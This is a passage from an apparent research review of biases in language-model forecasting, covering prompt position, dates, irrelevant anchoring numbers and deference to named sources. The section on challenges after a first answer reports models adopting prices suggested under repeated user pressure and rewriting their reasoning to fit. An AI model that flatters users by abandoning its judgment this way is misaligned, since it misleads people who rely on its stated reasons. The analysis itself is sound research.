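Karkar and Chopra put the news snippets at the end of the prompt, after the instructions, so the most recent information also came last. A model that gives extra weight to whatever comes last would have produced the same results even if it ignored dates.

Varying the two separately takes four prompts. Suppose a prompt contains one favorable and one unfavorable report about a company, one dated June 3 and the other June 10. Either report can have the later date, and either can come last. An invented model gives these forecasts:

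| Report with the later date | Report that comes last | Probability that the share rises |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | Favorable | 68% |
| Favorable | Unfavorable | 60% |
| Unfavorable | Favorable | 58% |
| Unfavorable | Unfavorable | 50% |

The average forecast is 64% when the favorable report has the later date and 54% when the unfavorable one does, a date effect of 10 points. It is 63% when the favorable report comes last in the prompt and 55% when the unfavorable one does, a position effect of 8 points. An experimenter who always lists the news from oldest to newest would have only the first and last rows, and would attribute the whole 18-point difference between them to recency.

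Ten articles have too many orders to test them all, but shuffling the articles for each sample averages out position effects in much the same way. To isolate the effect of dates, the experimenter also has to swap dates between otherwise unchanged articles, because real new and old articles differ in content. Dates mentioned inside the articles have to change too, or the model could detect the contradiction.

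A position effect is an error if the order carries no information, but a date effect may be reasonable, for example when the two reports are successive results from the same opinion poll.

### What position does on its own

Nelson Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that models often did worse at finding information in the middle of long prompts than at either end. Later models don't all share this pattern. *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026) tested models on choosing promising materials from long lists. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked almost nothing beyond the first 100 entries, while Gemma 4 31B chose from a wider part of the list. Many bias experiments vary position too little to detect such differences. Sun and Kok, for example, tested only the end of the prompt and left other positions to future work.

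The test closest to forecasting is in *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026). The researchers generated artificial risk levels between 0 and 1 and asked seven small open models whether the next value would be above 0.5. Each prompt contained a list of numbers and a written description that disagreed, and only one of them pointed to the right answer. When both covered the same period, the models were generally more accurate if the correct one came last. Written descriptions gained much more from the last position than numbers did.

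Carletti and colleagues also varied which source was newer, and found that the models followed the newer source more consistently than they heeded warnings that a source was unreliable. But the newer source was always correct in this part of the test, so the models were right to follow it. The result shows that the models used the timestamps, but it doesn't show that they gave them too much weight.

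Evidence can also have more influence when it comes first. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested the same piece of evidence in first, fourth, seventh and tenth place in a list of ten items, with the other nine neutral. Four of the models tested changed their stated belief more when the evidence came first than on average across the three later positions, though one of the four changed just as much when it came last. Adding the evidence in stages does not remove the problem. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), a language model could reach different final beliefs after seeing the same observations in different orders.

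More capable models also show position effects. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared a machine-learning paper with a copy containing a planted flaw, and often chose the original in one order but not in the other. Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in early 2026, had one of the most visible effects. Even when a model chose correctly in both orders, its stated confidence often changed, which matters for forecasting because a forecast is a stated confidence.

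These effects may partly cancel out in practice. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) tested question answering with realistic retrieval and found that good search software also puts misleading passages near the top. For over 60% of the questions, the first ten passages included at least one that was highly distracting. Because a favorable position helps misleading and useful passages alike, position had little effect on overall accuracy, and arranging the passages to suit the model worked no better than shuffling them. However, position could change individual answers greatly while having little effect on average accuracy, which matters to a person asking about one event.

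### What a date does on its own

The experiments that change only the dates on texts come from search and factual questions. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) studied reranking, in which a model sorts a search engine's results by relevance. Seven models, the newest of them from 2024, ranked 100 passages for each query. The researchers then put an invented publication date in front of each passage and had the models rank them again. The top passage got a date in 1926, the next one in 1927, and so on down to 2025 for the last.

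With the dates added, the ten highest-ranked passages were on average 0.8 to 4.8 years newer, depending on the model and the set of queries. The top ten places started with the ten oldest dates, so any passage that moved into them had to be newer than the one it replaced. A completely random reordering would have made the top ten 45 years newer on average. Fang and colleagues take the shift as proof of recency bias, but it could come from instability alone, if adding any text in front of the passages disturbs the ranking. The experiment lacked a control with the same date on every passage, or with the newest dates at the top.

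Their second test has the same gap. Four models chose the more relevant of two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. The researchers then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other one 2025, and asked again. The models switched in 8.9% to 25.2% of cases. A preference for recent content is plausible, but without a version that gives both passages the same date, the study can't show how many of these switches were due to the dates.

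*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) has a much cleaner design. It gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, with the date of each version and the date someone had supposedly collected it. The collection date is irrelevant, because downloading an old page does not update it. One question asked which team the ice-hockey player Jordan Harris played for on July 16, 2025. The older version named the Columbus Blue Jackets and the newer one the Boston Bruins.

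The researchers compared two prompts that differed only in the collection dates given for the two versions. In one prompt, the newer version was dated July 16 and the older one July 17. In the other, the dates were swapped. The researchers tested both orders of the versions and averaged the results, so position cannot explain the difference. Across 595 pages, five open models gave the correct, newer answer 38 to 51 percentage points less often when the older version had the date that matched the question. Accuracy for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77% to 28%.

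The models seem to have favored text whose collection date matched or was close to the date in the question. Swapping dates months away from the question date had much smaller effects. A preference for the newest label would not explain the result, since the outdated text had the earlier of the two collection dates. The effect remained when the other date was the day before the question date instead of the day after. Models might give similar extra weight to an article stamped with the day of the forecast, but this is untested.

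On a separate set of 128 pages, the swap changed the accuracy of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, two leading models of 2026, by at most 2.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Dates can also have too little influence. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested four open models on 50 cases in which official guidance or rules had changed. Each model received the same old document twice, once with a question date when the document still applied and once with a question date after it had been replaced. The dates alone changed the answers only slightly. If the prompt stated when the old guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. The two large models could use this information, but did not reliably infer from the dates that the document was out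 of date.

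## The pull of a number without a credible source

Experimenters test how a number affects answers without a credible source by attributing it to something that has no information about the question, such as a slot machine. Most of these experiments use questions about facts or other quantities. Only one of the main studies used forecasting questions, and its numbers came from more informative sources.

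### The slot-machine test

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, asked models how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died (78). Before the question, they told the model that a slot machine had stopped on 64 in one prompt and on 79 in another. The control prompt contained only the question. They repeated this with 50 factual questions, and took the questions and the low and high numbers from a collection of anchoring experiments on people.

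A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Owusu and Feldman used these probabilities, rather than written answers, to measure how likely the models were to continue with each of nine candidates (64, 67, 70, 72, 74, 76, 77, 78 and 79). They adjusted for the length of each candidate and rescaled the nine probabilities to add up to 1. This method detects shifts that written answers can hide. For example, if the probability of 78 falls from 50% to 35%, the model may well still write "78".

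Their measure of the shift is the total variation distance (TVD):

TVD = ½ · Σ |P(yᵢ | control) − P(yᵢ | anchor)|

Total variation distance (TVD) is the amount of probability that moved from some candidate answers to others. If the answer 78 loses 15 percentage points, all to lower ages, the TVD is 0.15. TVD doesn't show the direction of the shift, so Owusu and Feldman also checked whether the model's average answer had moved towards the slot machine's number, which it had in 82.5% of cases. The control prompt had no slot-machine sentence, so without this check, the shift could have come from the added sentence itself rather than the number in it.

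The experiments used three kinds of model from each of the Llama and Qwen families, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A base model has only learned to continue text. An instruction-tuned model has been further trained to follow instructions, and a distilled model has learned from the output of a larger one, in this case the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

### Confidence and resistance

The number moved a model's answer less when the model was confident. Owusu and Feldman defined confidence as the probability the model gave its top candidate in the control prompt. Each one-standard-deviation increase in confidence went with a drop of about 0.04 in the TVD, or four percentage points of probability. Accuracy made no measurable difference after they accounted for confidence. The slot-machine number would therefore shift the answer of a model that was confident Gandhi died at 70 about as much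 as that of a model equally confident in the correct age. The main results held when they expanded the test to 99 questions.

Part of this relationship may arise because TVD measures changes in probability. Suppose the number lowers the log-odds of the favorite answer by 0.5. An answer with a probability of 50% falls to 38%, a loss of 12 points, but one with a probability of 95% only falls to 92%, so the TVD is four times as large in the first case. Owusu and Feldman found the greatest influence at medium confidence, which is also where a given change in log-odds moves probability the most. Confidence still helps predict which answers will move, but showing that confident models give the number less weight would require repeating the analysis in log-odds.

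Owusu and Feldman also conclude that post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant, strengthens the link between confidence and resistance. With the two families combined, the link was negligible in base models and clear in post-trained models. The results for individual models are less uniform.

| Model | Change in TVD per standard deviation of confidence | Moved towards the low number | Moved towards the high number |
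|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | −0.055 | 92% | 92% |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | −0.053 | 64% | 78% |
| Llama, distilled | −0.066 | 92% | 84% |
| Qwen, base | −0.023 | 92% | 96% |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | −0.084 | 50% | 86% |
| Qwen, distilled | −0.017 | 74% | 90% |

Instruction tuning left the link unchanged in Llama and strengthened it only in Qwen. The distilled Qwen model had the weakest link, but it was built from a version specialized in mathematics, so it can't be compared directly with the base model in the table. Owusu and Feldman suggest that the base models' confidence scales differ, which would hide the link when their results are combined. If so, post-training may have made the models more alike without making confidence more protective.

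High numbers shifted forecasts by 2 to 13 percentage points more than low ones did, depending on the model, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the six models. The low number changed the instruction-tuned Qwen model's answers, but the average answer moved towards that number only half the time, as it would by chance.

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) traced which internal components of a model carry the anchoring effect and found that the components for low and high anchors overlap, so separate mechanisms for the two seem unlikely. Post-training changed which of these components mattered most.

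### How much of the shift belongs to the number

Any part of the prompt in an anchoring experiment could affect the answer, not just the number. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) tried to measure how much the number alone affected it. He adapted Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune test, using questions about what share of United Nations members are, for example, Asian or French-speaking countries. The low and high numbers were always 55 points apart.

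The model's estimate for each prompt was the average of all 101 answers from 0% to 100%, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. The high number usually raised the estimate. In Gemma 2B, the estimate rose by up to 36 points, about two thirds of the distance between the two numbers. In GPT-Neo, a much smaller model, the clearest shifts were between 4 and 10 points. On two questions, Llama 2 7B's estimate moved slightly in the opposite direction.

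On the original question about African countries, Llama 2's estimate rose by 63 points, more than the gap between the two numbers used as anchors. The model's training data very likely included a description of the experiment, and Valencia-Clavijo left this question out of his overall scores.

He measured the number's contribution with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. The members here are the parts of the prompt, and the earnings are the increase in the log-probability of a given answer. A small invented example has only two parts, a question and a number:

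| Parts in the prompt | Log-probability of the answer "40%" |
|---|---|
| Neither | −8 |
| Question only | −5 |
| Number only | −6 |
| Both | −4 |

The number adds 2 if it comes first and 1 if the question is already there, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.5. The question adds 3 if it comes first and 2 if the number is already there, so its value is 2.5. The two values add up to the full increase of 4. Valencia-Clavijo divided his prompts into four parts and ran all 16 combinations, so he did not have to estimate the values from a sample.

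He then averaged the number's Shapley value over all 101 answers and compared the averages for the high and low numbers. This comparison can't show whether the number pulled the estimate towards itself. Suppose the high number makes every percentage from 0% to 100% twice as likely as the low number does, perhaps because the text looks more like one that continues with a percentage. The Shapley value would be higher by 0.69 for every answer, but the estimate would be the same. His main significance test has the same weakness because it also averages changes in log-probability over all the answers.

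This could explain a puzzling result in GPT-Neo: the high number raised the estimates, but its average Shapley value was mostly lower than the low number's. The estimates and the Shapley values measure different things, although Valencia-Clavijo treats them as conflicting evidence. A better test would compare the number's Shapley value for answers close to it with its Shapley value for answers far from it.

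The same problem affects his ranking of the models. He lists Phi-2 among the three most biased, although its estimates on several questions moved by only about 2 points. Before weighting for statistical significance, such a shift adds 0.02 to a model's score, while a difference of 1 in the average Shapley value adds 0.76. His suggestion that larger models may be more sensitive to anchors relies partly on this ranking. The shifts themselves are better evidence, and they show that irrelevant numbers changed the estimates of these small, older models, often by a lot.

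### Known answers and unknown ones

A model can learn Gandhi's age at death because many texts state it, but no text can yet state next quarter's economic growth. The model's possible answers to a forecasting question are therefore probably more spread out than its answers about Gandhi, and an irrelevant number should move them more. This is an inference from factual questions, and neither Owusu and Feldman nor Valencia-Clavijo tested it.

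Confidence here means how stable a forecast is, not how close it is to 0% or 100%. A model can be very confident in a 50% forecast for a fair coin. Its 90% forecast for an election may be much less stable if it would have answered 75% almost as readily. Repeating the control prompt many times gives a rough indication of stability, because widely scattered forecasts suggest that a number without a credible source could shift them.

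The best support for the inference comes from *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026), which tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on well-known facts and on invented quantities, such as figures for imaginary commodities. The median anchoring index was 0 for the facts and between 0.90 and 1.01 for the invented quantities. An index of 1 means that the answers moved as far as the anchors did. Naming the experiment in the prompt made no difference.

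Copying the number may have been reasonable, as Bose points out. Nobody can know the price of an imaginary commodity, so a number in the prompt is the only clue to it. Forecasts fall somewhere between his two cases. The outcome is unknown, but the model usually has some information about similar events or the current situation, which should limit how far an irrelevant number can move the forecast.

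Bose's result also makes the good scores of newer models harder to interpret. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang used 50 factual questions with one number 50% above the true value and another a third below it. When the prompt attributed the numbers to a random-number generator, they had little average effect on GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5. The index was about 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b but 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Qwen nearly copied the numbers, since its answers typically differed by a factor of about 2.15 and the numbers themselves differed by a factor of 2.25.

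In a preliminary screening, GPT-6.1 Sol answered so many of the questions correctly that Jhang did not run the planned significance tests on its anchoring results. A model that can already answer a question doesn't need the random number, so its low score doesn't show how much the number would affect its answers to questions it can't answer. The answers from gpt-oss-120b, for example, did not shift toward random numbers in Jhang's factual questions but followed numbers almost completely in Bose's invented ones. The prompts also differed, so prior knowledge may not fully explain the difference.

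The number's plausibility could also matter. Jhang describes AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin, Hermann, Cyron and Aydin, as separating plausible from irrelevant anchors and varying how they enter the prompt. This distinction matters in forecasting because questions often contain a number that is neither random nor a prediction. "Will inflation exceed 5%?" includes a threshold, and people who write such questions tend to choose thresholds near values they consider possible. A model that moves its inflation forecast towards 5% may therefore be drawing a sensible conclusion from the question.

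### Forecasts with a hint

In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 62 questions from the prediction game Play the Future. The questions asked for numerical forecasts of things like share prices and the weather, and each came with a hint containing a low or a high number. Most hints were facts, but in 12 questions the hint was a prediction by "Tom from PTF", whom Lou and Sun treated as an expert.

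The models' forecasts followed Tom's number on all 12 questions, while facts affected them less consistently. Lou and Sun report an anchoring index of about 0.45 for the models, compared with 0.61 for people. The stronger models followed the hints more consistently than the weaker ones, whose answers varied more.

Tom's influence may not come from his status as an expert. He predicted the same quantity that the model had to forecast, while a fact such as a past share price is only indirectly related to next week's price. A reasonable forecaster might therefore also move further towards Tom's number than towards the past price. The prompt gave no track record for Tom, and the comparison did not include a version with the same number from a random source. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) examines the credibility of the source in suggestions about prices. The index of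 0.45 does not measure error, because some of the hints were relevant and justified an index above zero.

Lou and Sun tried four changes to the prompt, including instructions to reason step by step and to ignore the hint, but none removed the effect. Showing both the low and the high number helped somewhat. Both numbers are available in an experiment, but a person with a single quoted forecast would have to find a second one, and a badly chosen number could introduce a new bias.

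### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, which could give them a chance to notice that a number is irrelevant. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* compared 11 models and found that the reasoning models had the smallest anchoring effects, but still showed some. Larger models were less affected than smaller ones, and irrelevant numbers had less influence than relevant ones. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simulated price negotiations in which the seller tried to anchor the buyer. According to Jhang's account of the study, reasoning models were less affected there too.

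Reasoning models also tend to be newer and trained differently, so these comparisons don't show that the reasoning itself helped. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) varied how much seven models deliberated and found that more deliberation did not reduce anchoring. An instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered the average bias score on all five anchoring questions by only 0.015, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Five questions are too few to rule out a modest benefit from either method.

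The results for the distilled models in Owusu and Feldman's study don't show whether reasoning first changes the pull of a number without a credible source. These models learned from a reasoning model, but the researchers read the probabilities of the candidate answers directly, so the models had no opportunity to reason before answering.

Findings on model strength also appear to conflict. Lou and Sun found that stronger models followed hints more consistently, while the 11-model comparison found that larger models were less affected. The difference may come from the questions. Larger models remember more facts, and reasoning can help a model recall or calculate an answer. Both would make irrelevant numbers less influential on questions with known answers, but neither can provide a future share price. If this explanation is right, scores on factual questions will overstate how well strong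 models resist irrelevant numbers when they forecast. None of these studies appears to have tested this directly by showing the same model a random number before questions about the past and the future, with reasoning switched on and off.

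## The pull of a named or expert source

Lou and Sun never showed the models the same numbers attributed to anyone other than "Tom from PTF", so their test could not separate the effect of the source from the effect of the numbers. The most detailed test that keeps the number fixed and changes only its supposed author is about prices rather than forecasts.

### One price from seven sources

In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Maxime Cohen and Eddy Hage-Youssef asked two smaller models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, to act as a senior pricing strategist and recommend a launch price for a premium T-shirt. The product brief gave a unit cost of $12, a target margin of at least 50–60%, and competitors' prices of $10–35 for fast fashion, $40–95 for premium basics and $100–180 for luxury brands. On the control prompt, Claude recommended $63.71 on average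 and GPT $56.97.

The other prompts added one sentence, for example that an intern had suggested $52. Other versions attributed the price to a colleague, an external consulting firm, the user's direct manager, McKinsey, another language model or an unspecified "previous analysis". The suggested prices included each model's own median price, $10, which is below cost, and $1,000. Cohen and Hage-Youssef ran each combination 300 times. Including the follow-up conversations described below, they collected over 350,000 recommendations.

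The next table gives the anchoring index calculated from their published averages. The index compares Claude's answers after suggested prices of $52 and $78, and GPT's after $47 and $70. These are about 20% below and above each model's usual price.

| Source of the suggested price | Claude | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| A previous analysis | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Direct manager | 0.47 | 0.78 |
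| External consulting firm | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Colleague | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Another language model | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Intern | 0.30 | 0.52 |

Cohen and Hage-Youssef conclude that Claude weighted suggestions by the credibility of their source, while GPT did so mainly when the suggestion matched its own usual price. Their figures support the claim about Claude better than the one about GPT. When the suggested price was $70, GPT did treat all sources alike, raising its price by about $11 for both McKinsey and the intern. But a suggestion of $47 lowered GPT's price by $7.60 when it came from McKinsey and by only $0.66 when it came from the intern, a wider gap than Claude showed at $52 ($7.92 and $2.66). A $90 suggestion from McKinsey raised GPT's price by $21.28, compared with $12.94 for one from the intern.

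When the sources suggested $58, GPT's median price on the control prompt, all seven raised its average. The intern raised it most, to $63.04, so GPT moved away from the intern's number. Some of the effect therefore came from mentioning a suggestion at all, which makes these results harder to interpret. For that reason, the table compares a low suggestion with a high one from the same source.

A source can also change how much the answers vary without changing their average. When the suggestion was Claude's own median of $65, its average hardly changed, but the share of answers at exactly $65 rose from 33% to 68% if the suggestion was attributed to McKinsey and fell to 24% if it was attributed to an intern. This influence would not be visible in a single forecast or an average.

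McKinsey's high score looks like deference to a famous name, but the anonymous "previous analysis" scored almost as high. Compared with that analysis, McKinsey added 0.05 to the index in Claude and 0.01 in GPT, while the intern took off 0.28 in both. The models seem to have discounted a junior source more than they rewarded a famous one. (The comparison is imperfect, because the word "analysis" suggests that somebody did some work.)

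McKinsey had more influence than the unnamed consulting firm. But only the sentence about McKinsey included the detail that the company had hired the firm for pricing advice. A firm hired to study the price probably knows more about it than one that just offered an opinion, so the extra influence may have come from the name, the assignment or both.

Neither model accepted every suggestion. Claude's price moved by at most $1.62 when the suggestion was $10 or $1,000, regardless of who made it. GPT's price was less steady, rising by $2.81 when McKinsey suggested $1,000 and by as much as $9.46 when other sources did.

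Cohen and Hage-Youssef also repeated part of the test with vaguer cost figures, or without the target margin and customer acquisition cost. They found that the suggestions influenced the models about as much as before or slightly more, and present this as a sign that less information does not make the models more resistant. This is unsurprising, because someone who knows less about a product has more reason to listen to others.

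A third model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, showed little or no consistent reaction to the price or its source. The researchers dropped it because its answers were also somewhat incoherent. That may have been sensible, but the pattern in the table therefore comes from two of the three models they tried.

The experiment shows that the source changed the recommended price, but not whether McKinsey's suggestion deserved twice the weight of an intern's. The brief leaves room for many defensible prices, and nobody tested whether $52 or $78 was better by selling the shirt at both. Models might also respond to sources differently when forecasting, since forecasts can be checked against outcomes and a forecaster who defers to a bad source eventually gets a bad score.

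### Before or after the model's own answer

In another part of the experiment, each model first gave a price without any suggestion. The user then asked whether it was sure, suggested a price and named the source of the suggestion. If the model did not adopt exactly that price, the user repeated the challenge, up to five times in all. The table shows the share of conversations in which the model adopted the suggested price, with all seven sources combined.

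| Suggested price (Claude / GPT) | Claude, first challenge | Claude, by the end | GPT, first challenge | GPT, by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 / $10 | 0% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| $30 / $26 | 84% | 99.5% | 0% | 4% |
| $52 / $47 | 99.6% | 100% | 26% | 69% |
| $78 / $70 | 98% | 100% | 32% | 68% |
| $100 / $90 | 64% | 99% | 1% | 11% |
| $160 / $160 | 13% | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| $1,000 / $1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

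Claude adopted the $52 suggestion exactly in only 23% of cases when it came before Claude's answer, but almost every time when it came after it, as a challenge. Claude also rewrote its reasons. In one conversation, it had recommended $48 for a shirt as a competitive price for a premium basic. When told that an intern had suggested $160, it adopted that price and reclassified the shirt as a luxury product.

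Repeated pressure worked much better for high prices than for low ones. In conversations still unresolved after the first challenge, Claude resisted $10 to the end 87% of the time, but $160 only 19% of the time. Cohen and Hage-Youssef call the two prices equally indefensible, but the brief contains better grounds for rejecting $10. Selling at $10 loses $2 on every shirt in the first production run, while $160 is within the luxury range. Claude should still have taken into account that the brief placed the shirt in a cheaper category.

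The source still mattered after a challenge, wherever the results left room for a difference. Claude adopted $100 at the first attempt in 43% of conversations when the source was an intern, 79% when it was McKinsey and 90% when it was the previous analysis. GPT adopted a price of $47 in 4% of conversations when the source was an intern and 63% when it was McKinsey.

The researchers conclude that a challenge after the first answer moved both models more than the same suggestion beforehand, but their detailed results contradict this for GPT. A suggestion of $26 lowered GPT's price by $8.30 on average when it came before the first answer, but by only about $0.20 when it came as the first challenge. With a suggestion of $10, the figures were $5.26 and practically zero. GPT seems to have kept to its price once it had given one, as Gemma did in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment when its first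 answer was visible.

Ideally, a suggestion would have the same effect before or after the model's answer, because it contains the same information either way. But in this experiment, the wording changed along with the timing. Every challenge expressed doubt about the model's answer, and the first introduced the suggestion with "In fact", which implies that the user agrees with it. No version of the experiment used only "Are you sure?" or presented the suggestion neutrally after the first answer, so the results can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of the user's apparent doubt.

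### Forecasts from a human crowd

The median forecast of a large group is a simpler source. It has no famous name and usually doesn't influence the outcome, and researchers can check how accurate such medians have been.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The combined forecasts of the site's human users had a Brier score of 0.084, while GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored between 0.161 and 0.183. The human forecasters had the advantage of being able to follow the news while a question was open, whereas the models were given only its title and background. But some of the models may have memorized outcomes, which would have helped them. After Spiro removed the questions where this was most likely, the crowd scored 0.100 on the remaining 414 and the models scored between 0.212 and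 0.248. Spiro did not show the models the crowd's forecasts, but it would have been reasonable for a model to move its own forecasts a long way towards them.

In late 2023, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues gave 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament to GPT-4 and Claude 2 (*Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, 2024). One question was whether Bitcoin would reach $40,000 before the end of the year. Nobody knew the outcomes yet. Each model gave a range of probabilities, and the researchers used the midpoint as its forecast. They then told the model the crowd's median and asked it to revise its forecast if appropriate. The prompt said that individual forecasters rarely beat a crowd, but that crowds are sometimes wrong. The researchers repeated this procedure three times per question with each model.

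| Forecast | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's first forecast | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Model's forecast after seeing the crowd's median | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Plain average of the model's first forecast and the crowd's median | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Both models improved, but a plain average of the two numbers did slightly better than the models' own revisions. The preprint by Schoenegger and colleagues reports that the differences of about 0.01 between the last two rows are statistically significant. However, their test counts the three runs per question as separate observations, so it overstates the strength of the evidence from 31 questions.

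One might conclude that the models gave the crowd too little weight, but they could also have given it too much, or the right amount on average and the wrong amount on individual questions. The score of the crowd's median by itself would help to decide, but the comparison leaves it out. A formula narrows it down:

Score of the average = (model's score + crowd's score) / 2 − (mean squared gap between their forecasts) / 4

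The last term can't make the average's score worse, so with scores of 0.17 for GPT-4 and 0.13 for the average, the crowd's own score must have been at least about 0.09. Copying the crowd would have beaten both the average and GPT-4's revisions if the crowd's score was close to 0.09, but would have done worse than either if it was 0.15.

Schoenegger and colleagues also found that the models changed their forecasts more when they had started further from the crowd, with a correlation of 0.88 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for Claude 2. This rules out a fixed adjustment, but it does not measure the weight of advice, because the correlation would be 1 whether a model always moved a tenth of the way to the crowd's forecast or always copied it.

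When the crowd's median fell inside a model's range, the range narrowed, from about 18 to 14 percentage points for GPT-4 and from 12 to 8 for Claude 2. Agreement with a good source is a reason to be more confident. But the experiment didn't include a second forecast made without the crowd's median, so some of the narrowing, and some of the improvement in scores, may have come simply from asking the models to forecast again.

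GPT-4 and Claude 2 are long out of date. Bastani and colleagues found that by early 2025, GPT-4.5 was nearly copying the market prices in ForecastBench's prompts, so it is unlikely to have given them too little weight. Benchmarks that supply a price do not show whether a model follows it because it comes from a market or because it is the only number in the prompt. An experimenter could find out by attributing the same price to a market in one prompt and to a single unnamed trader in another. Repeating both prompts with the price raised by 15 points would test whether the model checks the number against other evidence before copying it.

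A forecast from another language model deserves less weight than one from a crowd. In Spiro's study, the errors of the three models had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. Averaging the forecasts of two equally accurate models with that correlation lowers the Brier score by only about 12%, compared with 50% if their errors were uncorrelated. The correlation does not prove that the models share a bias, because two forecasters who each give 70% to an event that doesn't happen make the same error even if 70% was the correct probability. In Cohen and Hage-Youssef's study, Claude treated another model's price much like an intern's, which may be about right, while GPT gave it more weight than a colleague's.

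### Forecasts in an expert's voice

A prompt can also use an expert's name without quoting any prediction. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write scenes set in the future in which a character looks back on recent events. According to OpenAI, both models' training data ended in September 2021. The experiment took place in mid-2023, so the researchers could compare the characters' figures for late 2021 and 2022 with the real ones. They collected 100 answers per prompt.

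In one scene, Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, gives a speech in October 2022 and lists the inflation rate for each of the past 12 months. In another, an unnamed economist lists monthly rates for a class of undergraduates. With GPT-4, the range of the economist's answers included the actual inflation rate in only four months. In every month, the range of Powell's answers included the rate that consumers had expected in a University of Michigan survey, but the actual rate was often at the very edge of the range.

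Checking whether the range of answers includes the right value is a weak test, because a wide enough range includes almost anything. For October 2021, the month after the training data supposedly ended, the middle 90% of GPT-4's answers for Powell ran from 2.5% to 6.25%. To show that his name made the forecasts better, Pham and Cunningham would have to compare average errors, or score the whole distribution of answers in a way that penalizes a wide spread.

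The two prompts differ in more than the name. The economist is teaching the Phillips curve, a relationship between inflation and unemployment, while Powell is speaking about monetary policy. Her list ends in June 2022 and his in August, and only his prompt gives the date of the speech. A fair comparison would have an invented Fed chair give the same speech.

The study's other results suggest that the story format can change the answers even when the story includes no expert. When asked directly who would win the 2022 Academy Award for best supporting actor, GPT-4 named the winner, Troy Kotsur, in 25 of 100 attempts, and often refused to choose or gave several names. When asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony on television, it named him all 100 times. Direct questions about inflation produced no figures, so the story format clearly made the models decline to predict less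 often.

Leaked knowledge is another possible explanation. Pham and Cunningham tested for this by asking about things nobody could have predicted from earlier data, including lottery numbers and the semifinalists of a college basketball tournament. Both models failed these questions, which makes a general leak unlikely, but a model could still have learned a few prominent facts, such as the winner of an Oscar.

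When another version of the prompt first mentioned Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Powell's inflation figures became lower and less accurate. One would expect news of a war involving a large energy exporter to raise an inflation forecast, so giving recent news too much weight does not obviously explain the drop. Naming an expert did not ensure that the model used true and relevant news well.

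### Three ways a name can act

A famous name can change a forecast for three different reasons, and each needs its own control.

A source's name may be evidence that its forecast is accurate, and a crowd's median influences a model almost entirely for this reason. To control for this, researchers can state the source's track record in the prompt, vary it, and check whether the model gives the source as much additional weight as a better record justifies.

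The stated record must be long to override what the model already believes about a real person. Suppose a model's impression of a famous investor carries as much weight as 20 past predictions, 14 of them (70%) correct. If the prompt adds a record of 6 correct out of 10, the combined estimate is 20 out of 30, or 67%. If it adds 600 correct out of 1,000, the estimate is 614 out of 1,020, or about 60%. With the short record, a model could reasonably trust the famous investor more than an unknown one with the same record.

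The speaker may also have power over the outcome. When a Federal Reserve chair predicts a cut in interest rates, the prediction is informative mainly because the chair helps to decide. The statement that Ray Dalio's views move markets gave Xiao and colleagues' models a similar reason to follow him. A prompt can remove this reason by asking about an outcome the speaker can't affect. For an investor, it could describe a private note that nobody reads until after the share price has settled. Keeping the prediction private wouldn't be enough for the Fed chair, who could still vote for the cut, but asking about inflation in a distant country would nearly remove the chair's influence.

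Prestige is the remaining influence of a name, beyond what the speaker's record or power can justify. A study can measure it by comparing forecasts made with the real name and with an invented name that has the same description. Both prompts must state the same record. Otherwise, replacing the real expert also removes information about past success that the model can legitimately use, and some of the difference between the forecasts may be justified.

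These controls work best together. Take once more a share that rises after 80% of earnings reports, and an invented model that gives these forecasts:

| Prediction in the prompt | Probability that the share rises |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Unknown investor, right in 600 of 1,000 cases, expects a fall in a private note | 73% |
| Famous investor with the same record expects a fall in a private note | 70% |
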